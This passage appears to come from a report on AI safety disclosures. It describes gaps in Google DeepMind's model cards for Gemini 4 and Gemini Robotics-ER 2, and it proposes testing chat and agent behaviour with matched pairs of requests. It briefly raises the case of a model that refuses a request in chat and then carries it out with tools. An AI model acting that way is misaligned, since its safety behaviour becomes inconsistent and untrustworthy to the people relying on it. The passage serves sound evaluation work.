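Google's reporting is more scattered. In late November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed a card for Gemini 4 Argon but none for Gemini 4 Carbon or Neon. In its card for the robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 2, Google DeepMind (2026) reports separately on avoiding harmful content, where the model performed about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, and following safety instructions, where it improved significantly. The card refers readers to a separate technical report for the agent tests. According to the AI Agent Index, Google gave no absolute figures for its tests of whether the older Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with usage policies.

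Separate chat and agent results are useful for comparing models from the same developer, but they don't show how often a model refuses a request in chat and then carries it out with tools. To find out, a company can ask its supplier for results on matched pairs, including the four counts behind the two scores. It can then run its own pairs with the rules and tools it plans to use.
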